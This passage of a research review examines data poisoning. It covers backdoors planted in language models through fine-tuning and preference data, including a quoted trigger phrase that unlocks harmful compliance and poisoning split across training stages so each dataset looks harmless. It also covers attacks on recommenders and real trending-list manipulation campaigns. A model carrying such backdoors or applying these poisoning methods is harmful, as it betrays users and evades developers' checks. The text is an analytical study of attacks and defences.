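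The attack's success also depends on the training method. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report a success rate of 11 percent on multiple-choice questions, apparently measured as an increase over the original model, and 5 percent on open-ended ones. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but both rates are far below KTO's 51 to 65 percent.

### From 200 votes to a commercial service

An attacker could produce 200 such ratings in a few hours, because they can vote on the answer whichever way the coin flip goes. It is harder to say whether 200 ratings would matter in a commercial system.

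The most diluted case that Hillel and colleagues describe had 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, so about 1 percent of the examples were poisoned. The model still chose the fake financial news 73 percent of the time. In a dataset as large as Meta's, 200 poisoned examples would make up 0.02 percent, about one-fiftieth of the share in that test. Meta's system also uses a reward model, which the experiments did not include.

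Coin-flip prompts would be fairly easy to filter out, although an attacker could find less obvious ways to get two different answers. A company could also check a factual claim before training on it. The clean examples in these experiments were general preferences, so few of them would have corrected the false claims. Honest raters would oppose a false claim about a popular product more than one about a wag.

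Hillel and colleagues call the changes persistent, but they do not train the poisoned model further on clean feedback in any of their six experiments. They show that the changes carry over to new prompts, which is little evidence about whether the changes would last through several updates.

### Count or share

In a running average, a burst's influence equals its share of the weight. By contrast, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

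Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but not when trained on 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, yet the attack was no less effective on the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one test, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German more than 80 percent of the time after a trigger, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

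These results are consistent with the arithmetic of averages. The trigger is like the rare word in the earlier linear example: clean text almost never contains it, so adding more clean text does little to correct the model's response to it. Hillel and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way. The poison's share of the data should matter more when the honest data covers the same subject.

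Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the number required varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 attempts to make an AI agent carry out hidden actions. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000.

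Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small poisoned dataset sometimes created a backdoor only after they added clean examples of the same task. With the clean examples, the model could learn to link the bad behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. In *SilentCall*, clean data mainly kept the backdoor hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger.

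The main objection to the 250-document result is its narrow scope. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some support to this caution. When 0.01 percent or less of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after all later training. At 0.1 percent, the backdoor was almost invisible after pretraining, but after fine-tuning it worked at least once in 32 tries on 22.5 percent of prompts. Lowering the poisoning rate in a fixed dataset also lowers the number of poisoned documents, so the low-rate results don't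 show whether the rate or the number matters.

### Whether the newest examples count most

An attacker would gain nothing from timing if only the number of poisoned examples mattered. Souly and colleagues tested whether timing matters by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the poisoned examples at the beginning of training, at the end or mixed throughout. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

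Mixing the poisoned examples throughout training worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well when there were 100 or more, while putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because later training on clean data undid their effect. This is roughly what one would expect from a forgetting factor.

The results differed for small numbers of poisoned examples. Twenty at the end had no effect, but twenty at the beginning still had some effect after the clean training. A forgetting factor would produce the opposite result. Souly and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning makes the bad behaviour harder to learn, but have no good explanation. With 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000, an attacker needed fewer poisoned examples at the end.

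These tests used a constant learning rate. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, poison added at the end was ineffective because the final steps barely changed the model.

The reason is clearest in AdamW, the most widely used training algorithm for language models. At each step, it shrinks the parameters slightly and then adds an update based on the current data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, treat the finished parameters as a weighted average of all these updates. If ηⱼ is the learning rate at step j, T is the number of steps and w sets the amount of shrinkage, update i has a final weight of

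ηᵢw × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁w) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂w) × … × (1 − η_T w).

Each factor in brackets is a forgetting factor. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the newest updates have almost no weight, and the weight peaks when about

1/√(ηwT)

of the run remains, where η is the starting learning rate. With ηwT at 25, for example, the data that counts most arrives with a fifth of the run still to go. Bergsma and colleagues add a correction that moves this peak later, because early updates also lose their effect as the rest of the model changes.

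Researchers tested how the timing of training data affects what a model learns, using useful data instead of poison. They trained models of 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time. In one experiment, the learning rate dropped sharply after 70 percent of the run. The model learned most about code when that text came before the drop rather than at the end. The same pattern may hold for poison, but an attacker can rarely exploit it, because developers usually decide the order of the data, and many shuffle it.

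Clean training after the attack can remove a backdoor, but the speed varies. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples preceded them. Clean examples that directly taught the opposite behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the German-language backdoor to below 30 percent. In continued pretraining of another model, success rates that had all started near 100 percent fell slowly, at speeds that depended on how the attacker had spread out the poisoned data.

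None of these studies varies only how recent the poison is. Souly and colleagues' test of data order comes closest, because it keeps the number of poisoned examples and the learning rate the same. But it also moved an equal number of clean refusals along with the poison, and it took place within one fine-tuning run. A better test would insert identical poisoned ratings into either an early or a late update in a long series, then compare the models after each update.

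### Poisoning successive stages of training

Language models usually go through several kinds of training after pretraining, so poison added at one stage has to survive the later ones. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that this makes attacks on early stages much less dangerous, because the attacker often has no control over the later training.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused a harmful request. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2 percent) made the model comply with more than 90 percent of harmful requests containing the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games."

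Clean preference training then reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero, whether it used DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. By contrast, Zhan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on programming tasks removed almost none of a coding agent's backdoor. The results probably differ because Sanderson and colleagues' clean preferences taught the model to handle harmful requests safely, which is the behaviour the backdoor changes.

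An attacker who poisoned both stages did much better. The table gives results for the smallest model. The first column is the share of fine-tuning refusals that the attacker poisoned, and the second is the share of preference pairs that the attacker reversed.

| Poison in fine-tuning | Poison in DPO | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
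| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed poisoning budget between stages works better than using it all in one. The advantage over DPO poison alone is modest, and the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of examples. The difference between the last two rows is larger. Poison in the later stage mattered more. This favours an attacker who can only vote, since user ratings normally enter at the preference stage.

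Reward models were harder to poison. Reversing 5 percent of the preference pairs or poisoning 2 percent of the refusals had almost no effect alone. Doing both created a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. A company that tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were harmless.

Sanderson and colleagues also gave the two stages different triggers, as two independent attackers might. When a prompt contained both triggers, the model's behaviour closely followed the poison from the DPO stage. The model may have favoured that poison because it was more recent, but the DPO stage also used a different training method and different data, which could explain the result instead.

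In a final experiment, the developer used fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO on clean data largely suppressed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. Poison introduced during DPO survived into the last stage.

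## Recommenders that predict from recent behaviour

Few chatbot users rate the answers they get, but a shop or video service can train on almost everything its users do, including clicks, purchases and finished videos. Anyone with an account can supply this data.

A sequential recommender takes a user's latest interactions in order and predicts the next one. Someone who has just looked at a tent, a sleeping bag and a camping stove might see a gas canister next. Most of these systems store an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for every item. They combine the embeddings of the user's recent items into a single embedding for the user, then give each candidate item the score

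user embedding · item embedding.

The highest-scoring items go into the user's recommendation list. SASRec, a standard research model, combines the user's past items using self-attention, a technique from language models that learns how much weight to give each one.

### Recent items and recent logs

Sequential recommenders can favour recent data in two ways. First, they predict from only a user's latest items, often the last 50 or 200 in research. This window slides forward with every click, which changes the recommendations without any training. Second, the company may keep training the model on recent logs from all its users.

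A fake click in someone's history affects that person's recommendations until newer clicks displace it. That might take minutes for a heavy user and months for someone who shops twice a year. If the same click enters the training logs, it can affect everyone's recommendations for as long as the model retains what it learned from that click.

The newest items in a user's history usually matter most. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) found that, on MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, removing ten items from the end of the training sequences cut one measure of SASRec's ranking quality by 56 percent. Removing ten from the beginning or middle cut it by less than 1 percent. In *S2-CAR* (2026), deleting half the items in the last part of a history always made SASRec less accurate, but deleting half of those in the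 middle did little or no harm. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) found that losing a user's last 15 ratings generally did more damage than losing the first 15, especially for models that take order into account.

This pattern depends on the data. *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026) reports that shuffling users' histories before prediction made almost no difference on data from the games shop Steam and the shopping dataset Diginetica. An attacker would therefore gain little there by making an item the most recent in a user's history.

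### ByteDance's minute-level updates

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system, built by TikTok's creator ByteDance, that trains on user actions as they arrive. One program matches each action, such as a click, with the information the model had when it made the recommendation, to form a training example. A separate copy of the model learns from the example immediately. Every minute or so, the system sends the embeddings that have changed to the machines that serve users. It sends the rest of the neural network only once a day, because that part changes more slowly.

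The system also stores the training examples. Engineers can retrain the model on them when they change its design, so fake clicks could affect it again months later.

Liu and colleagues used a public set of advertising clicks to measure the benefit of fresh data. They trained a model on five days of clicks, then simulated updates over the next two days. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked advert above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

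| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

The gains are small, and updating every five hours achieved most of them. The company saw a much larger effect in a live test on one of its advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 percent on each of seven days. The age of the competing model's data, which Liu and colleagues don't report, might explain the difference. If the live result is typical, an operator would be reluctant to slow updates for security. But the public data suggests that moving from half-hourly to five-hourly updates would lower AUC very little.

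Two of Monolith's memory-saving rules could also hinder attackers. The system gives a user or item its own embedding only after it has appeared a certain number of times, and deletes embeddings that have been inactive for too long. An attacker promoting a new product would first have to generate enough activity to reach that threshold. After that, the main obstacle is honest interactions with the same product, which are few if the product is obscure.

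### Adding items to real histories

In a profile pollution attack, the attacker inserts or replaces a few interactions in a real user's history, for example through malware that clicks on items in the user's name. Because the account and most of its history are genuine, checks for fake accounts are unlikely to detect the attack.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, assume an attacker who knows the model and has all its training data. The attacker adds one or two items to the end of every user's training history in order to promote a target item. Any item in the catalogue is a candidate, and retraining the model to test each one would take far too long. Du and colleagues instead estimate the result of retraining with an influence function. If the attacker changes one of n users' histories, the target's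 error changes by approximately

−(1/n) × gᵀH⁻¹(new gradient − old gradient).

The two gradients show how the changed and original histories affect the model's parameters during training. H describes the curvature of the training error, and multiplying by its inverse turns that effect into an estimate of where the parameters would end up. The vector g then converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the target's error. If the result is negative, the model would recommend the target more. The attacker adds the item with the largest estimated effect and repeats the process if the budget allows a second item.

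The factor 1/n is the same dilution as in an equally weighted average. Every user's history counts equally in training, however old it is, so this experiment does not weight the training logs by recency.

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs access to only 10 percent of users. The attacker knows the model or has built a good imitation of it, and replaces one or two items in each of those users' histories with the target item. A program learns which positions to replace through reinforcement learning. In the first stage, it earns a reward for placing the target among dissimilar items, and for choosing positions so that the stretches of history between them differ from one another. The recommender then learns to associate the target with many different interests. In the second stage, the program is also penalized if the altered histories differ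 too much from the originals.

Su and colleagues' attack changes about 1,200 of the million interactions in MovieLens-1M, while Du and colleagues' attack changes about 12,000. In Amazon's beauty-product reviews, where histories are short, adding one item to every history increases the data by about a tenth. Du and colleagues' attack therefore makes a small change to each user's history but a large change to the dataset as a whole.

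### Adding fake users

An injection attack uses Sybil accounts with invented histories. The recommender doesn't use these histories when it serves real users, so the attack can work only through training. If enough fake users view a popular shampoo and then the target item, the model may start recommending the target to real people who have just looked at the shampoo. The model's reliance on each user's latest item can then help the attacker.

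Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, assume an attacker who cannot see inside the model but can collect 10 percent of real interactions from public reviews. The attacker trains a substitute model on these interactions and uses it to generate histories for fake users, who number 1 percent of the real users.

Earlier attacks of this kind reward the target for outscoring the items a user already likes. This pushes those items down, and the recommender becomes noticeably less accurate. Zhao and colleagues instead minimise

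Σ (score of a liked item − score of the target)².

The target then tends to rank close to the liked items, because ranking it higher brings no further gain. To write a fake history, the attacker starts with a random item and repeatedly adds one that the substitute model gives a high probability and that differs from the items already chosen. The attacker then retrains the substitute on the fake histories and writes better ones, repeating this until there is no further improvement.

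### How much exposure the attacks gained

All three groups tested their attacks on the same Amazon beauty data, which covers 22,363 users and 12,101 products. The table shows the percentage of users whose top ten recommendations included the target. NARM, BERT4Rec and CL4SRec are other sequential recommenders.

| Attack | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: one item added to every history | SASRec | 10.3% | 43.2% |
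| Du and colleagues: one item added to every history | NARM | 12.6% | 37.2% |
| Su and colleagues: one item replaced in 10% of histories | NARM | 0.3% | 15.0% |
| Su and colleagues: one item replaced in 10% of histories | BERT4Rec | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues: 1% fake users | SASRec | 0.01% | 4.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues: 1% fake users | CL4SRec | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The first two rows are probably not comparable with the others. A list of ten holds fewer than one in a thousand of these products, so a randomly chosen target should appear on about 0.08 percent of lists. Du and colleagues chose their 15 targets at random but report a rate of more than 10 percent before any attack. They most likely ranked each target against a small sample of products instead of the whole catalogue. If so, their figures greatly overstate how often users would see the target, although the attack clearly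 raised its rank.

The attacks also succeeded on other datasets. Su and colleagues raised the target's exposure on two sets of film ratings from 0.5–2.2 percent to 14–30 percent. Zhao and colleagues raised exposure on Amazon's sports and toy products from almost nothing to 4.1–5.9 percent, but they promoted only one unpopular product per dataset, and another might have been easier or harder to promote.

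An attacker is most likely to want to promote an obscure item. Du and colleagues' attack did little to promote the least popular fifth of items on most datasets, but Su and colleagues' attack raised such items from zero to between 1 and 20 percent of recommendation lists, depending on the dataset and model.

The evidence on detection is weak, because none of the three groups ran a detector to find the fake users or altered histories. Du and Zhao and their colleagues mainly treat a small loss of accuracy as a sign that an attack would go unnoticed. In Zhao and colleagues' test on SASRec, the share of beauty shoppers whose next item appeared in the top ten recommendations fell from 7.7 to 7.3 percent. ByteDance's live model varies from day to day because of drift, so an operator could easily miss a change that small. But a sudden rise in one product's exposure would also be a warning sign.

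Su and colleagues also tested their attack against adversarial training, in which the operator trains the model on deliberately altered histories to make it less sensitive to them. They report that this defence reduced the target's exposure by about 27 percent, to around 8 percent of users, compared with a reduction of at least 39 percent for rival attacks. These figures imply that the target reached about 11 percent of users without the defence. None of the paper's main results match that figure, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

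The number of accounts needed could be a serious obstacle. One percent of the beauty shoppers is 224 fake users, but one percent of a service with 15 million daily users would be 150,000. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that fake users making up just 0.05 percent of the total could increase a target's exposure, which would still mean 7,500 accounts on the same service. It also cautions that the attack has not been tested against a real platform's fraud and bot detection.

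### Whether the position of an inserted item matters

None of the three attack papers tests recency directly by inserting the same item at the beginning, middle and end of the same histories and comparing the results. Du and colleagues always add items at the end. Su and colleagues use a program that selects the positions, but they don't report which ones it selected most often.

A control experiment by Du and colleagues shows that adding items to the end of each history is not enough to promote the target. In MovieLens-1M, SASRec's exposure of the target was 13.5 percent without an attack, 13.7 percent with randomly chosen items added at the end, and 48.7 percent with carefully chosen items added there.

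Su and colleagues suggest that adding items at the end works better for long histories, because attention then favours recent positions more strongly, and that replacing items works better for short ones. Some of their results fit this. On MovieLens-20M, where users have rated an average of 144 films, a simple attack that adds the target and popular films reached 22 to 24 percent of users, while a more sophisticated replacement attack reached 9 to 19 percent. On the beauty data, where histories average nine items, the replacement attack did better with NARM, but both attacks failed with BERT4Rec. The two attacks also insert different items, so position may not explain the difference.

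The removal tests described earlier are stronger evidence that recent items matter, but they might not apply to poisoning. SASRec trains by predicting the next item at every position in a history, and each prediction counts equally, so an item inserted halfway through still teaches the model that it follows the item before it. Its position probably matters more when the model uses that history to make a recommendation. An attacker who wants to influence one person today should therefore act just before that person's next visit, but there is little evidence that changing the model for everyone requires putting items last.

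### Giving suspicious users less weight

Many defences learn to recognise one kind of fake user and fail when attackers change their methods. In *LoRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by also using a language model's general knowledge of fraud.

LoRec prompts a Llama 2 model with a description of each user's history to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. A detector trained on examples of one known attack combines the language model's response with signals from the recommender to give every user a suspicion score. During training, LoRec periodically reduces the weight of users with above-average scores and increases the weight of the others. An honest user who occasionally looks suspicious can regain lost weight, while a fake user's weight should fall steadily.

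The researchers tested LoRec on SASRec with fake users making up 1 percent of the total. They measured how often real users' top 50 recommendations included a target item, across three or four types of attack.

| Dataset | No defence | LoRec |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon games | 0.46–0.90% | 0.07–0.11% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 1.98–5.65% | 0.44–0.58% |
| MIND (news) | 0.10–0.26% | 0.004–0.012% |

LoRec was far better than the other defences in the comparison, including against attacks that its detector had not trained on. It had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy in the news data. The language model was useful even without the recommender's signals, though less so than the full system. On the games data, it reduced the range to between 0.24 and 0.43 percent.

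The attacks in these tests were fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues' attack put its target in the top ten for about 4 percent of beauty shoppers, but Zhang and colleagues did not test LoRec against it or against profile pollution, which would be a harder case. Reducing a polluted user's weight also discards that person's honest data, and if the attacker has altered every history, there are no clean users left to favour.

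LoRec would also need changes to work in a system like Monolith. It adjusts users' weights over repeated passes through the data, but Monolith trains on each example only once. By the time LoRec had identified a fake user, that user's clicks would already have changed the live model.

### After the next update

These experiments give little evidence of how long an attack lasts. Du and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker finishes altering the data before training begins. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) that reviews 48 papers on attacks, gives a standard formulation in which the model is also trained on one fixed mixture of honest and malicious data. Published measurements of how poisoning fades in a recommender that keeps updating seem to be rare or nonexistent.

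The half-life calculated earlier for a running average may be a poor guide, because a recommender influences the data it later learns from. Once an attack has pushed a product into people's lists, some of them will click on it, and those clicks are honest evidence in its favour. Suppose the attack has raised a product's exposure by an amount E, and honest reactions to that extra exposure justify a fraction r of it. With a forgetting factor λ, the next value is roughly

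λE + (1 − λ)rE.

If nobody likes the product, r is 0 and the effect fades at the usual rate, with a half-life of 693 interactions when λ is 0.999. If r is 0.9, the half-life is ten times as long. If r is 1, the extra exposure never fades, because users' interest in the product sustains it. The effect of a burst may therefore last much longer for a decent but unknown product than for a poor one.

The effect can also last because little data from honest users corrects it, as with the rare word in the earlier linear model. If an attack links a product to an unusual interest, few honest users may ever see the recommendation. Monolith would eventually delete an inactive product's embedding, but occasional fake clicks could keep the product active.

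Liu and colleagues' simulation could measure part of this with little modification. It feeds two days of advertising clicks to a model in up to 100 consecutive batches and tests the model before each batch. A researcher could poison one batch and record how highly the model ranks the target after each later batch. But poisoned recommendations cannot change clicks that were already recorded, so measuring the feedback would require simulated users or a live system.

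## Campaigns against trending lists, feeds and ratings

Laboratory attacks on recommenders leave open whether anyone attacks real platforms this way and how long the effects last. The best evidence from real platforms concerns trending lists and ratings, where a short formula turns people's actions into a score. Manipulating such a score does not change any learned parameters, so the effect should end when the formula stops counting the attacker's data, unless other people have reacted to the score in the meantime.

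### Why a small burst can top a list

A trending list with time-decayed scores adds up the weights of all the posts about each topic. With a half-life of h hours, a topic's score is

Σ 2^(−age of post in hours / h).

If the weight of each post halves every h hours, a topic that receives a steady r posts an hour settles at a score of rh/ln 2, or about 1.44rh. Suppose the half-life is one hour and people write 1,000 posts an hour about a football club. The club's score is about 1,443, although it collects 24,000 posts a day. If an attacker's accounts publish 2,000 posts about a café within a minute, the café's score jumps to 2,000 and passes the club's. It falls below the club's score again after 28 minutes.

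Some trending lists measure growth by dividing a topic's current volume by its usual volume. A club that gets its usual 1,000 posts an hour scores 1. A phrase that goes from 10 posts an hour to 300 scores 30, so it ranks far higher with less than a third of the posts. Under this rule, a phrase that nobody has used before is the easiest to promote.

### Fake trends on Twitter

Twitter, now X, showed users a list of trending keywords that it refreshed every five minutes. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough study of attacks on this list. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and these attacks are "ephemeral" because the attackers delete their posts almost at once.

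In a typical attack, hundreds of accounts posted the same keyword within a few minutes. Each account posted once and surrounded the keyword with random words from a Turkish dictionary, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The text only had to get past Twitter's spam filters. The attackers then deleted the posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter's algorithm did not check for deletions, so the posts still counted toward trends.

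Deleting the posts hid the bots from anyone who clicked on the new trend, and let the client who had paid for it publish the first visible posts. It also let the attackers use stolen accounts whose owners were still active, since the owners rarely saw what their accounts had posted. In a sample of 1,031 attacking accounts, 486 otherwise appeared to belong to real people. Elmas and colleagues contacted 13 of these people. Some did not know about the posts, and others knew but felt helpless or did not think they mattered much.

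To confirm how the scheme worked, the researchers opened a new account and gave its password to a "free followers" service advertised through fake trends. Over six months, the account posted and deleted 563 messages containing keywords that were about to trend.

Because the posts used in past attacks had been deleted, the researchers looked for them in the Internet Archive, which had stored a 1 percent sample of all tweets and notices giving the exact time of each deletion. They matched this sample to a list of every Turkish trend since July 2013, then examined several thousand trends by hand for bursts of meaningless posts that soon disappeared. The earliest case they found dated from June 2015.

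The researchers used the hand-labelled trends to build a simple automatic test. A trend counts as fake if the sample contains at least four deleted random-word posts about it, and if more than 45 percent of all random-word posts about it were later deleted. Four posts in a 1 percent sample correspond to about 400 in total. On trends from February 2019 onwards, which the researchers had set aside for testing, the rule found 98.9 percent of the fakes and produced no false positives.

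Between June 2015 and September 2019, the test found 19,485 different fake keywords and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them. The researchers also recorded the top 50 trends every five minutes from 18 June to 1 September 2019 to measure how prominent the fakes were. On an average day, fake trends made up 47.5 percent of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five and 19.7 percent of those that reached the worldwide top ten. The Turkish figure peaked at 68.4 percent, four days before Istanbul reran its mayoral election. These are minimum estimates, because the sample misses some attacks.

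| | Fake trends | Other trends |
|---|---|---|
| Typical age of posts when the keyword enters the list | About 5 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Typical time on the list after entering in the top ten | 105 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Typical number of posts, by Twitter's own count | 18,000 | 27,000 |

In 70.6 percent of cases, every attack post in the sample was already gone when the keyword reached the trending list. The attacks created at least nine in ten of the fake trends, rather than just boosting existing ones.

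The last row of the table is only weak evidence that a sudden rise can beat a larger volume, because fake trends had more undeleted posts than other trends in the public sample. Elmas and colleagues suggest that Twitter may have left suspicious accounts out of its published count. If so, it apparently still counted them when choosing trends.

An estimated 94.8 percent of attacks succeeded. The true rate is probably lower, because the test would often have missed attacks with too few posts to trend. Most fake trends entered the list at night, whereas other trends tended to enter in the morning. The attackers may have chosen hours when a burst of posts faced less competition, or they may have wanted to reach people who browse in the evening.

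A few groups ran these attacks as a business. Of the 6,566 fake keywords that trended in 2019, about a third were advertisements, mostly for betting sites, and an eighth were political. One group of accounts promoted 80 slogans for Turkey's governing party and 80 for its main rival.

### When genuine users take over

A burst of posts can keep a topic on the list even after those posts have lost their weight, if people who see the topic there start writing about it themselves. In the earlier example, the café fell behind the football club after 28 minutes. But if its place on the list prompts 1,000 genuine posts an hour, its score never drops below the club's, even after the original 2,000 posts have lost all their weight. In the same way, genuine clicks on a promoted product can keep a recommender showing it.

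The attacks that Elmas and colleagues traced varied in how much real users took up the slogans. Only bots ever posted the slogan of a café in Samsun, and further attacks kept it on the trending list. A slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition candidate in Istanbul, began with an attack at 17:11, but popular users then adopted it and drew in a wider public.

The third was a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out", which bots pushed onto the list in September 2018. Much of the public reaction was hostile to the slogan, but a trending algorithm that counts posts treats hostile and supportive ones the same. Newspapers covered the controversy, and several academic studies later attributed the hashtag to ordinary users because the posts that started it had disappeared.

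Adoption probably explains part of the difference between 105 and 60 minutes in the table, but the study can't be used to determine how much. Stronger bursts and repeated attacks would also keep a keyword on the list for longer. About 147,000 accounts posted the 2019 keywords without deleting their posts, and only 817 of these also belonged to the attackers' network. Some of the rest were presumably working for the clients rather than posting spontaneously.

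The simplest remedy is to stop counting a post once its author deletes it, or to lower a trend's rank for each deletion. Reddit, a discussion site, calculates its rankings from current votes, so an attacker gains little from votes that are later withdrawn. Either change would still allow bursts of posts, since attackers could leave the posts up, but moderators, readers and the owners of stolen accounts could then see them.

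The researchers reported the weakness to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021.

### Bans and replacement accounts

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) extended the earlier data to 2022 and found about 29,000 fake trends and 212,916 bots. Twitter had purged the bots in bulk six or seven times since June 2018 (the paper gives both figures), either by suspending them or by stopping them in some other way.

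The largest purge, in October and November 2021, stopped more than 10,000 accounts. The share of fake trends in Turkey's daily top five had averaged 30 percent since January and fell to 10 percent by March 2022. By November 2022 it had risen to 20 percent. An earlier decline, from 25 percent in May 2020 to 11 percent that November, is harder to attribute to Twitter, since lower demand during the pandemic might also explain it.

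Attackers recovered by switching to accounts they already had or could buy. Among bots still on the platform in February 2023, 65 percent had joined their first attack when their accounts were more than a year old, and only 14 percent within three months of the account's creation. Discounting activity from new accounts would therefore have missed most of them. Frequent attacks did not raise the risk of removal either. About 40 percent of accounts were gone, whether the sample included one attack from them or more than 20.

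The accounts were also hard to recognise from their profiles. At the time of their last recorded attack, 87 percent had no undeleted posts from the previous month, so they looked abandoned. A researcher or moderator who examined only the visible posts would have found no sign of the attacks.

Many purged bots had already served their purpose. Of the accounts that stopped in June 2018, when Turkey held a general election, 85 percent had started before that month. A client who needs a slogan to trend before a particular vote loses little if the accounts are removed afterwards.

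In February 2023, two hundred bots posting within one minute were enough to push a complaint that Elon Musk had ruined Twitter to first place in Turkey's trending list and eighth worldwide. In early April 2023, the month before another Turkish general election, the daily share of fake trends still varied between 9 and 35 percent. Elmas's data end there, so they do not show whether X still counts deleted posts.

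### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

A personal video feed is harder to study than a trending list, because every user sees a different one and a trained model selects the videos. The most prominent alleged attack on such a feed concerns Romania's presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few had expected to do well, won the first round on 24 November 2024. On 6 December the constitutional court annulled the result.

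According to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, the court relied partly on intelligence findings that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media to promote Georgescu. The declassified documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 but were hardly active before those two weeks. If this is accurate, the campaign resembled the Turkish ones in its use of old accounts and a short burst of concentrated activity.

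Later that month, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on large online platforms. It took the declassified reports into account, according to ANSA's *EU probes TikTok over Romanian presidential elections* (2024). The Commission is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced risks to elections. A finding on that question would not by itself establish whether the campaign worked.

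The case was still open nearly two years later, in October 2026, when the Commission was asking TikTok for more evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Cojocaru (2026) reported in *TikTok este anchetat de Comisia Europeană după documentele trimise de România* that Romania had also sent the Commission confidential documents.

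On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender over the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the app keeps showing people the same kind of material because of what they watched before. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had concluded that a social network's recommender might break the DSA. The finding does not concern manipulation by outsiders, so it is not evidence that they manipulated the feed in 2024.

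The main dispute is about Russia's role. A report by the US House Judiciary Committee, which has a Republican majority, draws on documents that TikTok supplied. According to the committee, TikTok repeatedly told the Commission and the Romanian authorities that, in its assessment, Russia did not run a coordinated operation to boost Georgescu. TikTok did report finding a network in Romania in December 2024, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a coordinated campaign need not be Russian.

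Public reports on the case do not measure how much any of these accounts changed TikTok's ranking. Georgescu's videos may have spread because fake accounts boosted them, because real viewers liked them, or because an early boost brought them to viewers who then liked them. TikTok could estimate the direct effect by recalculating old rankings without the suspected accounts. That estimate would still understate the total effect if some real viewers saw the videos only because of the boost.

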